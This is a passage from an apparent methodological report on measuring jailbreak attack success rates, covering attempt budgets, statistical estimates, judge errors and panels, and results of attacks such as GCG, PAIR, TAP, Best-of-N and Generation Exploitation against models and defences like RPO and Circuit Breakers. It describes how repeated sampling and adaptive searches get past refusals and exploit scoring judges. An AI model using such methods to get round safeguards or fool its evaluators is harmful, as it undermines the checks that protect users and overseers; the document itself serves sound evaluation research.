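The inconsistency largely disappears once the failures count too. If p is the share of requests that the testers got answered, T is the average time for a success and every failure used one full 30-minute session, then the time spent for each success is

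T + 30 × (1 − p) / p.

This gives about 42 minutes for RR, 29 for CYGNET, 27 for LAT and 17 for DERTA, the same order as the success rates. The figures are approximate because some requests took up more than one tester's time. Still, RR and DERTA differ by about 25 minutes on this measure, compared with only 1.3 minutes in the original averages.

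## Counting attempts, budgets and successes

Success rates and average times to break a defence depend heavily on how testers count. The same replies can give a success rate of 10% or 99%, depending on whether testers count attempts or requests and how many attempts they allow.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary medical trial to explain the problem. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. To claim that the new treatment is better, the trial's researchers have to use these figures to estimate survival among future patients. Both estimates must also measure the same thing. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part.

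An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack gets a request answered, given a threat model and a rule for counting successes. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its probability (measurement validity).

Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee either condition. Once a developer has trained a model on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing, as with public templates. The procedures also don't have to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech.

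Comparisons between categories of harm are particularly doubtful, because testers rarely match the difficulty of the requests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the earlier version of *JailbreakRadar*. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that these models are easy to misuse for political campaigns.

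### One reply against 392

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of success within K attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, about 40% for 50 and 98% for 392.

The last figure comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation had many more chances to succeed. It collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising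 one for the judge. GCG revised its string 500 times and then got a single reply to the final version.

A request with p = 0.01 would nearly always count as a failure under GCG's rule and as a success under Generation Exploitation's. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of GCG's 500 strings and counting a success if any of them works. This would equalise the number of replies, although GCG would still use far more computation.

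They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 replies to each request under every setting. Under most settings, about 20% of single replies succeeded. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, however, was higher under settings that made the replies more varied. Greater variety lowered the chance of success per reply for many requests, but for others it raised that chance from practically zero to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts. Most of the apparent advantage of these settings therefore came from asking repeatedly.

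### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chu and colleagues allowed most of their iterative attacks up to 50 revisions per request, but sampled only one reply to each plain request. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, and the best of the 17 jailbreaks succeeded 88% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each, at a sampling temperature well above normal, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success.

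The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% can't show whether the best jailbreak was really better. Some of the requests were also very mild. Chu and colleagues found that models answered 78–94% of the plain requests in six of the 16 categories on the first try. Those six categories contain only 60 requests, so even if all 60 succeeded, about 73 of the other 100 must also have succeeded within 50 attempts to give a rate of 83%. Some of these successes may be garbled replies that the judge passed by mistake, since garbled replies are more likely at high temperatures.

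In a later experiment at an ordinary temperature, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B. Their model judge found a successful reply to half of the requests, although it had found none in the main experiment, where each request got a single reply. One of the researchers checked informally and put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 7B is small and old, but the result shows that one refusal can be poor evidence of how a model responds to repeated requests.

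A jailbreak study should therefore also report results for the plain requests, using the same settings and number of attempts. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much the jailbreak adds beyond the effect of repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, which randomly changes each prompt, as a more demanding baseline. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes would report success on 39.5% of requests within 50 attempts, even if none succeeded.

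### Two targets with the same average

Suppose the publisher is choosing between two chatbots that must each keep the endings of 100 novels secret. Both reveal an ending in 10% of single attempts. Chatbot A has a 10% chance of revealing any given ending each time a reader tries. Chatbot B always reveals the endings of the same ten novels and never reveals the other 90.

If a reader makes 50 attempts at each novel, Chatbot A should reveal 99.5% of the endings (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), while Chatbot B will still reveal only 10%. The chatbots are equally safe with readers who try only once, but B is the better choice if the publisher expects persistent readers. B may also be easier to fix, because it fails on only ten novels.

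Putting the average of 10% into the formula would give 99.5% for both chatbots. The formula applies to one request at a time, so testers have to work out the result for each request and then take the average:

success within K = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

For a given average p, the success rate within K attempts is highest when every request is equally difficult. The more the requests differ in difficulty, the more the simple formula overestimates this rate.

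Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a similar pattern when they tested two defences on the same model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The first defence stopped 99.8% of the attempts but failed on 12 requests, while the second stopped 95.6% and failed on ten. Taken at face value, these percentages mean that the first let through about 20 attempts across its 12 requests and the second about 440 across its ten. The difference between 12 and ten could easily be chance, but the defence with the better record per attempt had no visible advantage against a persistent attacker.

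An attacker may instead need a prompt that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore also considers a stricter rule that counts a request as successful only if all k attempts succeed. With five attempts, Chatbot A would have a rate of 0.001% and Chatbot B would still have 10%, so B now looks worse.

### Predicting success over many attempts

Testing thousands of attempts at every request is expensive, so researchers try to predict success from smaller samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a beta distribution to describe how p varies between requests. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. If s(n) is the observed success rate within n attempts, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

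s(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − s(n)] × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the share of requests that still fail by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.4. That share falls from 30% to 12%, so the predicted success rate is 88%.

A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its p. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts then gets p = 0, which implies it will never succeed. If its true p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

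Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about six. The simpler method's average error was 12.04 points. They also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to reach 95% success. In the three cases they reported, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

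These are good predictions, but they apply to attacks that start afresh at every attempt. The value of α also depends on the attack, target, judge and set of requests, so testers would have to estimate it again if any of these changed.

### Searches that learn from earlier attempts

In an adaptive search, the result of one attempt influences the next. The chance of success may rise as the attacker learns or fall if the search gets stuck, so the formula, which assumes a constant p, does not apply.

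In *PsychJail* (2026), a trained attacker that could take several turns against a small Llama 3.1 model succeeded on 67% of requests by the first turn, 78% by the second and 80% by the third. If every request had the same 67% chance at each turn, the rates after two and three turns would be 89% and 96%. The actual rates may be lower because earlier turns made later ones less effective. Or the easier requests may have succeeded first and left the harder ones, which would slow the rise even if earlier turns had no effect on later ones. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

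Testers can still use the formula if they restart the entire search each time and count each complete run as one attempt. PAIR's separate streams could be counted this way if they share no information. The result would be the rate of success within K runs, and testers would also have to report how many queries each run may use.

### Plotting success against the budget

A curve showing the share of requests answered at each budget avoids most of these assumptions. It also shows the budget at which one attack overtakes another. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse than a trained attacker model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, the random attack succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

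Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their budgets. With one reply per request, a story template succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting attack that ran five searches of up to five revisions each succeeded on 64%. When the template got five replies per request and the rewriting attack got only one search of five revisions, the template's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack then had one starting point instead of five, as well as far fewer attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts. Still, a reader who saw only one pair of figures could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attack was stronger.

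Testers don't need a new experiment for every point on the curve. If they have stored M independent attempts at a request and k of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, the chance of success within ten is 19%. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation but warn that the attempts must really differ. In an early version of their experiment, one attack sent the same prompt each time to a target whose settings left almost nothing to chance, so its 100 attempts amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. They recommend checking how many of the replies are distinct.

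This shortcut doesn't work for adaptive searches, because testers can't rearrange attempts that depended on one another. They can instead record when each search first succeeded. Some searches will reach the limit or end early without a success, and testers know only that success would have taken longer. Statisticians call such results censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death, can include censored results without treating them as permanent failures.

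Suppose testers run ten searches and two succeed on the first attempt. A software fault then stops three of the others, and one of the remaining five succeeds on the second attempt. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share that survive both attempts as

(8/10) × (4/5) = 0.64,

which means 36% success within two attempts. Counting the interrupted searches as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 43%. The estimate is sound only if the interruptions had nothing to do with how close a search was to succeeding. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for agents that may end a task early, although its subject is consistency and not jailbreaks.

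*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis to jailbreaks of AI agents. It counts the attack strategies tried before one works and estimates the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. The earlier calculation for AISI's expert searches assumed a constant hazard, but the hazard may fall simply because only the hard requests remain. *Helpful to a Fault* therefore allows each harmful request its own hazard pattern when it compares attacks in different languages.

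### What to count as the budget

| Budget | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Messages to the target | Their length, and any work between them |
| Tokens | The amount of text that models read and write | Calculations on the target's weights, and human effort |
| Money | Anything the attacker pays for | Unpaid work, free access and changes in price |
| Hours | Working time or running time | Differences in skill, hardware and team size |

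Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process, and companies usually charge by the token. In the study by Chu and colleagues, a plain request averaged about 15 tokens and a prompt from a public template about 677. With 50 queries each, the template would use about 45 times as many input tokens as the plain request. If testers also counted the replies, and each reply were 500 tokens long, the template would use only about 2.3 times as many tokens in total.

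The word "step" can be misleading because attack designers use it differently. Chu and colleagues found that GCG's designers counted rounds of optimisation, while TAP's counted queries to the target. In their own tests, Chu and colleagues limited most of the iterative attacks to 50 prompt revisions but allowed GCG 500 steps. GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes for the 160 requests, compared with 772 for TAP. They treat these times as rough because some attacks had to wait for outside services.

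Testers should measure the budget in the unit that would limit the attacker. Queries are a natural choice if a company blocks accounts after a certain number of suspicious messages. For someone running an open model on their own computer, computing time matters more than the number of queries. Working hours suit searches by human experts. Testers can compare human and automated attacks by how much money they cost, but prices change, so testers should also publish the number of tokens and hours behind the total.

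Nguyen and colleagues recommend separate counts for calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge, and for any gradient calculations. A reader can then recalculate the cost at different prices, which a single total for "queries" would not allow.

### Attempts, requests and people

The success rate per attempt can be very different from the success rate per request. Suppose an attacker succeeds on the first attempt for nine requests and fails 91 times on a tenth. The success rate is 9% per attempt and 90% per request. More failed attempts at the tenth request would lower the per-attempt rate further without making the target any safer.

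The success rate per attempt is useful for estimating how often a given prompt works, provided every request gets the same number of attempts. The success rate per request is more useful for estimating how much a persistent attacker can obtain.

The success rate also depends on whether the attacker must use one template for every request or can try several on each. Against GPT-4, the best of the three public templates in the earlier table succeeded on 62% of requests. An attacker who could try all three on each request would succeed on between 62% and 100%, depending on how much the templates' successes overlapped. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both counting rules.

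The best template in a test also tends to look better than it is. Suppose 20 templates each have a 10% chance of success on any request, and testers try them all on 22 requests. If the results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one template succeeds on five or more requests, giving it a measured success rate of about 23% or higher. Testers should therefore measure the best template's success rate again on new requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across versions of an attack, which would show whether a high rate depended on one unusually effective version.

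Suppose that a randomly chosen person has a 2% chance of getting a certain ending from the publisher's chatbot in one evening. If 50 people try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. This is true whether everyone has the same 2% chance or 2% of people always succeed and the others never do. One person who tries on 50 evenings also has a 64% chance if success is a matter of luck each evening, but only a 2% chance if it depends entirely on who is trying.

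The combined result of a competition with hundreds of contestants can't show how likely one person is to succeed. Organisers could estimate this by reporting results for each contestant, or by plotting success against the number of people in randomly chosen groups. These estimates would still be imperfect because contestants share ideas and often choose which targets to attack. The combined result is more relevant for a public chatbot, because many people can attack it.

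### What a report must state

To let readers compare a success rate with another, a report must state:

- what counts as a success, who or what judged it, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or requests;
- the exact target, including its version, system prompt, filters and settings;
- which requests the testers used and how they chose them;
- the number of attempts, turns, separate searches and testers, with the rules for stopping and restarting;
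- all the resources the attack used, including work to develop or tune it;
- how often plain requests succeeded with one attempt and with the same number of attempts as the attack;
- the result for every request, including failures and interrupted searches.

Many reports leave out some of this information. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of success rates were often ambiguous and that published code often omitted the calculation. Readers usually can't correct the comparison unless the researchers kept detailed records. Results for individual requests are especially valuable because they allow a more precise comparison than two overall percentages do.

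### Comparing two targets on the same requests

Suppose testers use the same attack and budget on two targets, X and Y, with 200 requests. They record whether the attack succeeded on each request within the budget:

| | Succeeded on Y | Failed on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on X | 40 | 36 |
| Failed on X | 16 | 108 |

The attack succeeded on 76 requests against X and 56 against Y, or 38% and 28%. The difference of ten percentage points comes entirely from the 52 requests on which the results disagree. If b is the number that succeeded only on X, c the number that succeeded only on Y and n the total, the difference is

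d = (b − c) / n = (36 − 16) / 200 = 0.10,

and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(52 − 2) / 200 ≈ 0.035.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 17 percentage points. If the testers treated the paired results as two separate samples, the interval would be about 1 to 19 points. The paired interval is narrower because many requests are easy on both targets or hard on both.

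The same calculation works for two attacks on one target. Dou and Yang tested two versions of X-Teaming on 200 requests; only the first version succeeded on 47 of them, and only the second on 25. The calculation gives a difference of 11 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 19. If the two attacks' results differ on only a few requests, the approximation becomes unreliable and testers should use an exact method.

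The calculation treats the 200 requests as independent, so the interval will be too narrow if the prompts come from a handful of templates. Human testers create another kind of dependence, because someone who finds an attack on X may then try it on Y. Evaluators can reduce this dependence by randomly assigning different people to the two targets, or by varying which target each person attacks first.

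Testers should also choose the budget for the main comparison before they see the results, and keep it low enough that the two success rates don't both approach 100%. If they instead pick the budget with the largest gap after seeing the curves, they will tend to exaggerate the difference, and the ordinary 95% interval won't account for that choice.

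## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All the calculations so far depend on the judge's marks. A mark of 1 is supposed to mean that the target gave harmful help, but it can be wrong because the request was harmless or because the reply didn't provide what was requested. For example, the publisher's chatbot reveals no secret if it tells a reader the new novel's title, or if it invents an ending when a reader asks how the novel ends. A judge who hasn't read the novel would probably still count the invented ending as a success.

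### Was the request harmful?

Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten political requests and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, which shows how easily harmless requests get into a test. They also read Llama 3's answers. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts, the model wrote a bland greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. When asked for campaign materials, it treated the request as marketing because the word "political" didn't appear. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy, but a judge that counted every answer as a success could still give it a high rate for political misuse.

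Other categories in the same set have this problem. The adult-content requests include one for tips on using dating apps and one about how adult websites charge subscribers. No reasonable reading of a company's policy forbids answering either.

Harmless requests in a test also make attacks look more alike. Suppose 30% of the requests are harmless, every target answers them, and those answers count as successes. On the other 70%, one attack succeeds 2% of the time and another succeeds 20% of the time. The overall success rates are 31% and 44%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.4.

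Testers can prevent this by writing down, for each request, which rule a helpful answer would break, and by rewording requests that only ask whether the model is able to do something. Some cases will remain borderline. For example, OpenAI's policy at the time forbade "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether general advice counts as facilitating. OpenAI has also changed the policy several times, so a test that relies on it should state which version it uses.

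### What counts as harmful help

Judges apply different standards to the reply. The judge in *JailbreakRadar* counts a relevant reply as a success if it gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to help, even if the content is incomplete or fictional. StrongReject, a widely used scoring method, rates how specific and convincing the reply is. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, people labelled replies by how far the model complied, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. AISI's stricter standard for universal jailbreaks requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards.

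The looser standards suit a study of refusals, since a model that tries to help with a harmful request has failed to refuse even if its answer is useless. But they are a poor measure of how much damage an attacker could do. Success rates based on different standards can't be compared, however accurate the judges are.

### Keyword rules, model judges and people

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a success unless the reply starts with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". It takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it can misjudge unhelpful replies that don't use a listed phrase and replies that refuse at first and then help. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a small random sample of the successes that five model judges had all confirmed. About a fifth of these replies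 opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then gave the requested substance. One called the request emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A person who reads only the first lines would make the same mistake as the keyword rule.

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues report that an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a keyword-style rule judged the replies. When a ChatGPT model judged them, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

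Model judges read the whole reply and compare it with the request. Some are classifiers trained only for this task, and others are general models given written instructions. They can handle much more varied language than a keyword rule can, but a reply's tone can skew their verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

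Researchers usually check model judges against human judgments, although people also disagree with one another, and having them read thousands of replies is expensive. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a reply was harmful. Checking whether the chemistry in a reply is correct takes an expert, although an ordinary labeller can usually tell that the model has complied with the request.

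### Six evaluators on the same replies

Researchers usually check their chosen judge on their own data, which makes it hard to know which judge is best. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals, from four older models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, with refusals removed, and people labelled 73 of them as successful attacks.

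Five of the six evaluators need a general model as a judge, and Mu used the same model for all five, so the differences among them come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own trained classifier.

JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. It splits the request into smaller questions, scores the reply on each and combines the scores. StrongReject was next, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench agreed on 88.3% of JailbreakQR. The judges from JailbreakBench and *JailbreakRadar*, which rely mainly on a single overall verdict, agreed noticeably less often.

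Accuracy can be misleading when most attacks fail. On JailMeter-Eva, a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but Mu's other figures imply that it flagged 85 attacks as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. JADES made ten false alarms and missed six real successes.

Each dataset comes from the designers of one of the evaluators, who may have built the same idea of success into both. JADES and JailbreakQR share designers, so JADES's result on that dataset could overstate how well it works. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence, because it beat the evaluator published with that data. Both datasets are fairly small and in English, and the models that wrote the replies are old. The results support choosing a structured evaluator over one that gives a single overall verdict, but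 testers still need to measure the structured evaluator's errors on replies from the models they are testing.

### How judging errors change a success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors. It uses three quantities:

- α (alpha) is the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that really give harmful help.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
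- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge marks as successes.

A share α of the replies are real successes, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − α, are failures, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the success rate that testers can expect to measure:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

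Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. A set of fixed templates has a true success rate of 0.2%, and an adaptive attack has one of 8%. The expected rates are

fixed: 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%,

adaptive: 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.92 ≈ 0.090, or 9.0%.

The adaptive attack succeeds 40 times as often as the fixed templates, but the judge's verdicts would put the ratio at only about four. In 10,000 replies to the fixed templates, the judge would catch 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly count about 200 failures as successes. False positives add nearly the same amount to both attacks' rates, so the measured difference is 6.9 percentage points, much closer to the true difference of 7.8. When success is rare, a ratio of two measured rates is therefore much less reliable than their difference.

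### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Testers have people label a sample of replies, called the calibration set, and estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's marks with those labels.

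The correction requires TPR and FPR to differ. If they were equal, the judge would be as likely to flag a failure as a success, and its marks would contain no information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the calibration set and the test replies are independent samples. The judge must have the same error rates on both, which is the hardest condition to meet because FPR depends on what the failures look like. Nearly any judge will recognise a one-line refusal, so a calibration set full of them will make FPR look lower than it is on long, evasive answers.

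Even a good calibration set may be too small to measure rare successes. If people label 500 failures to estimate an FPR of 2%, chance could easily produce an estimate of 1.5% or 2.5%. The corrected rate for the fixed templates would then be about 0.8% or below zero, instead of the true 0.2%. For the adaptive attack it would be 8.5% or 7.5%, close to the true 8%. These errors grow as TPR and FPR get closer, because the correction divides by their difference.

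When few replies are flagged, people can read all of them. In the example, they would read about 218 of the 10,000 fixed-template replies and find 18 real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests a less laborious method, in which testers multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirm. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. Testers also can't use the precision measured in another test. In the example, the judge's precision is about 8% on the fixed templates and 80% on the adaptive attack, although its TPR and FPR are the same for both.

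### Errors that depend on the target or the attack

A comparison of two targets can be unfair even when both are scored by the same judge, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. It misses more successes on the first target and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Readers couldn't tell why the rates differ from a report that gave only the judge's accuracy.

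Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harmful help, which rarely happened with other models. Long replies may also affect judges. HarmBench found that success rates fell when target models could write longer replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused the drop, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

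The kind of judging error can also depend on the attack. Strings of odd characters may make a target model produce nonsense that resembles an answer. In Generation Exploitation, the judge counted some replies as successes even though they contained only technical markers and no words, until Huang and colleagues filtered such replies out.

A separate calibration set for each combination of target and attack would deal with this, but it requires much more labelling. A shared set requires less, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when a judge's error rates differ between two models, correcting both with the same calibration can itself bias the comparison.

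### When a search finds the judge's mistakes

An adaptive search keeps the prompts that its scorer rates highest, including any that score well only because the scorer is wrong. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, raised its score by repeating a phrase that the target then tended to echo. A fixed template can also produce a reply that a judge wrongly counts as a success, but nobody revises the template to make such errors more frequent.

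For two jailbreak defences, Nasr and colleagues included the HarmBench classifier's score in the attacker's reward. They point out that an attacker can learn to fool harmfulness classifiers used as scorers too, since these are also machine-learning models.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, even when the attacker learns nothing. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a target that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on 1% of requests after one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts. A 100-attempt search would therefore look far more effective than a one-shot template, even though neither had succeeded. In practice, the errors won't be fully independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will often misclassify similar ones, so the false successes would be concentrated on fewer requests.

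*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for these effects in five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. Best-of-N got up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a version of GCG used a judge's scores to guide its search. The researchers ran a trained version of StrongReject on all the replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies it flagged and considered 1,437 of them, about 22%, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The researchers conclude that the judge's mistakes account for part of the reported success of many attacks, particularly Best-of-N.

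StrongReject could be right about most replies and still get this low figure. A judge that wrongly marks one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success will produce about ten false successes for a request with 10,000 failed attempts. Mu also tested a different version of StrongReject on replies from less extreme searches.

The paper's title refers to the finding that four other judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. This result needs some caution because StrongReject had already flagged every reply in the sample as harmful. A judge that behaved exactly like StrongReject would therefore score 50%, however well it did on ordinary replies. The experiment shows that these judges often share StrongReject's mistakes, so a search that exploits one judge may also fool another.

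Testers should at least use one judge to guide the search and a different one for the final count. They can also collect several flagged replies per request, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, so that a single false alarm doesn't decide the result.

### A panel of five judges

A panel of judges can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose five judges each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and an attack counts as a success when at least four of them say it succeeded. If their errors were independent, the panel would catch 92% of real successes and wrongly flag about three failures in 100,000. Real judges have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement will be smaller.

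Franco used such a panel to check attacks on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A fast scorer guided each search and flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and Franco counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four classified it as one.

The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged successes, depending on the campaign (the pairing of target and attack). The lowest figure was for PAIR against Opus 4.8. PAIR's success rate was about 49% and TAP's about 16% on the scorer's marks alone, but 8% and 9% after the panel's review. PAIR covered fewer kinds of request, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but nearly all of its apparent lead came from the scorer. The highest figure was for TAP against Fable 5.1, the only campaign with a different scorer. Without that campaign, the range is 15.5%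 to 71.8%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges. It called only 20% of all the reviewed replies harmful, while the others each called between 58% and 67% harmful. For most replies, the four-vote rule therefore required all the other judges to agree. Franco's earlier panel had the opposite problem, since one of its three judges accepted at least 99% of the replies it reviewed.

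Franco kept every vote and recalculated the results for each possible threshold. The table gives the share of attempts that counted as jailbreaks under TAP and PAP, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

| Votes required | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.45% | 10.39% | 9.91% |
| At least two | 4.13% | 9.91% | 9.75% |
| At least three | 3.53% | 8.68% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
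| All five | 0.82% | 1.37% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold, but the order of the other two depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, and better when the rule requires three or more.

The panel's biases appear to affect the gaps between models, although Franco argues that they don't because the same five judges reviewed every target. In the table, raising the threshold from four votes to five lowers the rate by 76% for Opus 4.8, 70% for Fable 5 and 50% for Fable 5.1. The judges evidently disagreed more about replies from some models than from others. Fable 5.1's harmful replies may have been more blatant, or its writing style may have affected the judges. Only human labels for a sample from each model could settle this, and Franco acknowledges that nobody has audited these rates at scale.

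The panel also can't recover successes that the scorer missed, because it reviews only flagged replies. Franco therefore calls the reported rates lower bounds. Missed successes do lower the reported rates, but the panel can also confirm a reply that gives no real help, so the true rates could still be lower than reported.

Testers can look for missed successes by having people read a random sample of the unflagged replies. Suppose a fixed-template test has 10,000 attempts and 20 known successes. If people read 300 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful, as many as 1% of the unflagged replies could still be missed successes. That is about 100 replies, five times the number already found. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 replies. Testers can use their reading time better by sampling more heavily from replies that the scorer almost flagged, as long as they correct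 for the uneven sampling when they calculate the total.

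## What happened when the same targets faced several methods

Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 defences they tested, whose papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they didn't use the same methods on each. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from gradient search, a trained attacker model, evolutionary search and human contestants, and followed the test procedure in the defence's own paper. They warn that the resulting success rates can't be compared across defences.

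The tests also left out one kind of defence, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. Instructions hidden in that material can't change the plan, so an attack would have failed in most of the test scenarios. These agents can do fewer tasks, because they can't use what they read to decide what to do next. Even so, the 12 results don't show that every possible defence would fail.

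### Two defences against harmful requests

Only two of the 12 defences deal with harmful requests. RPO adds to the prompt a passage that an optimisation algorithm has tuned to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers retrains the model using examples of attacks. On requests from HarmBench, the trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. GCG, the gradient search, succeeded 96% of the time against RPO.

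Nasr and colleagues broke RPO with GCG, an attack that was already two years old, and ran it as its designers had described it. The two rates against RPO are too close to 100% to show which method is stronger.

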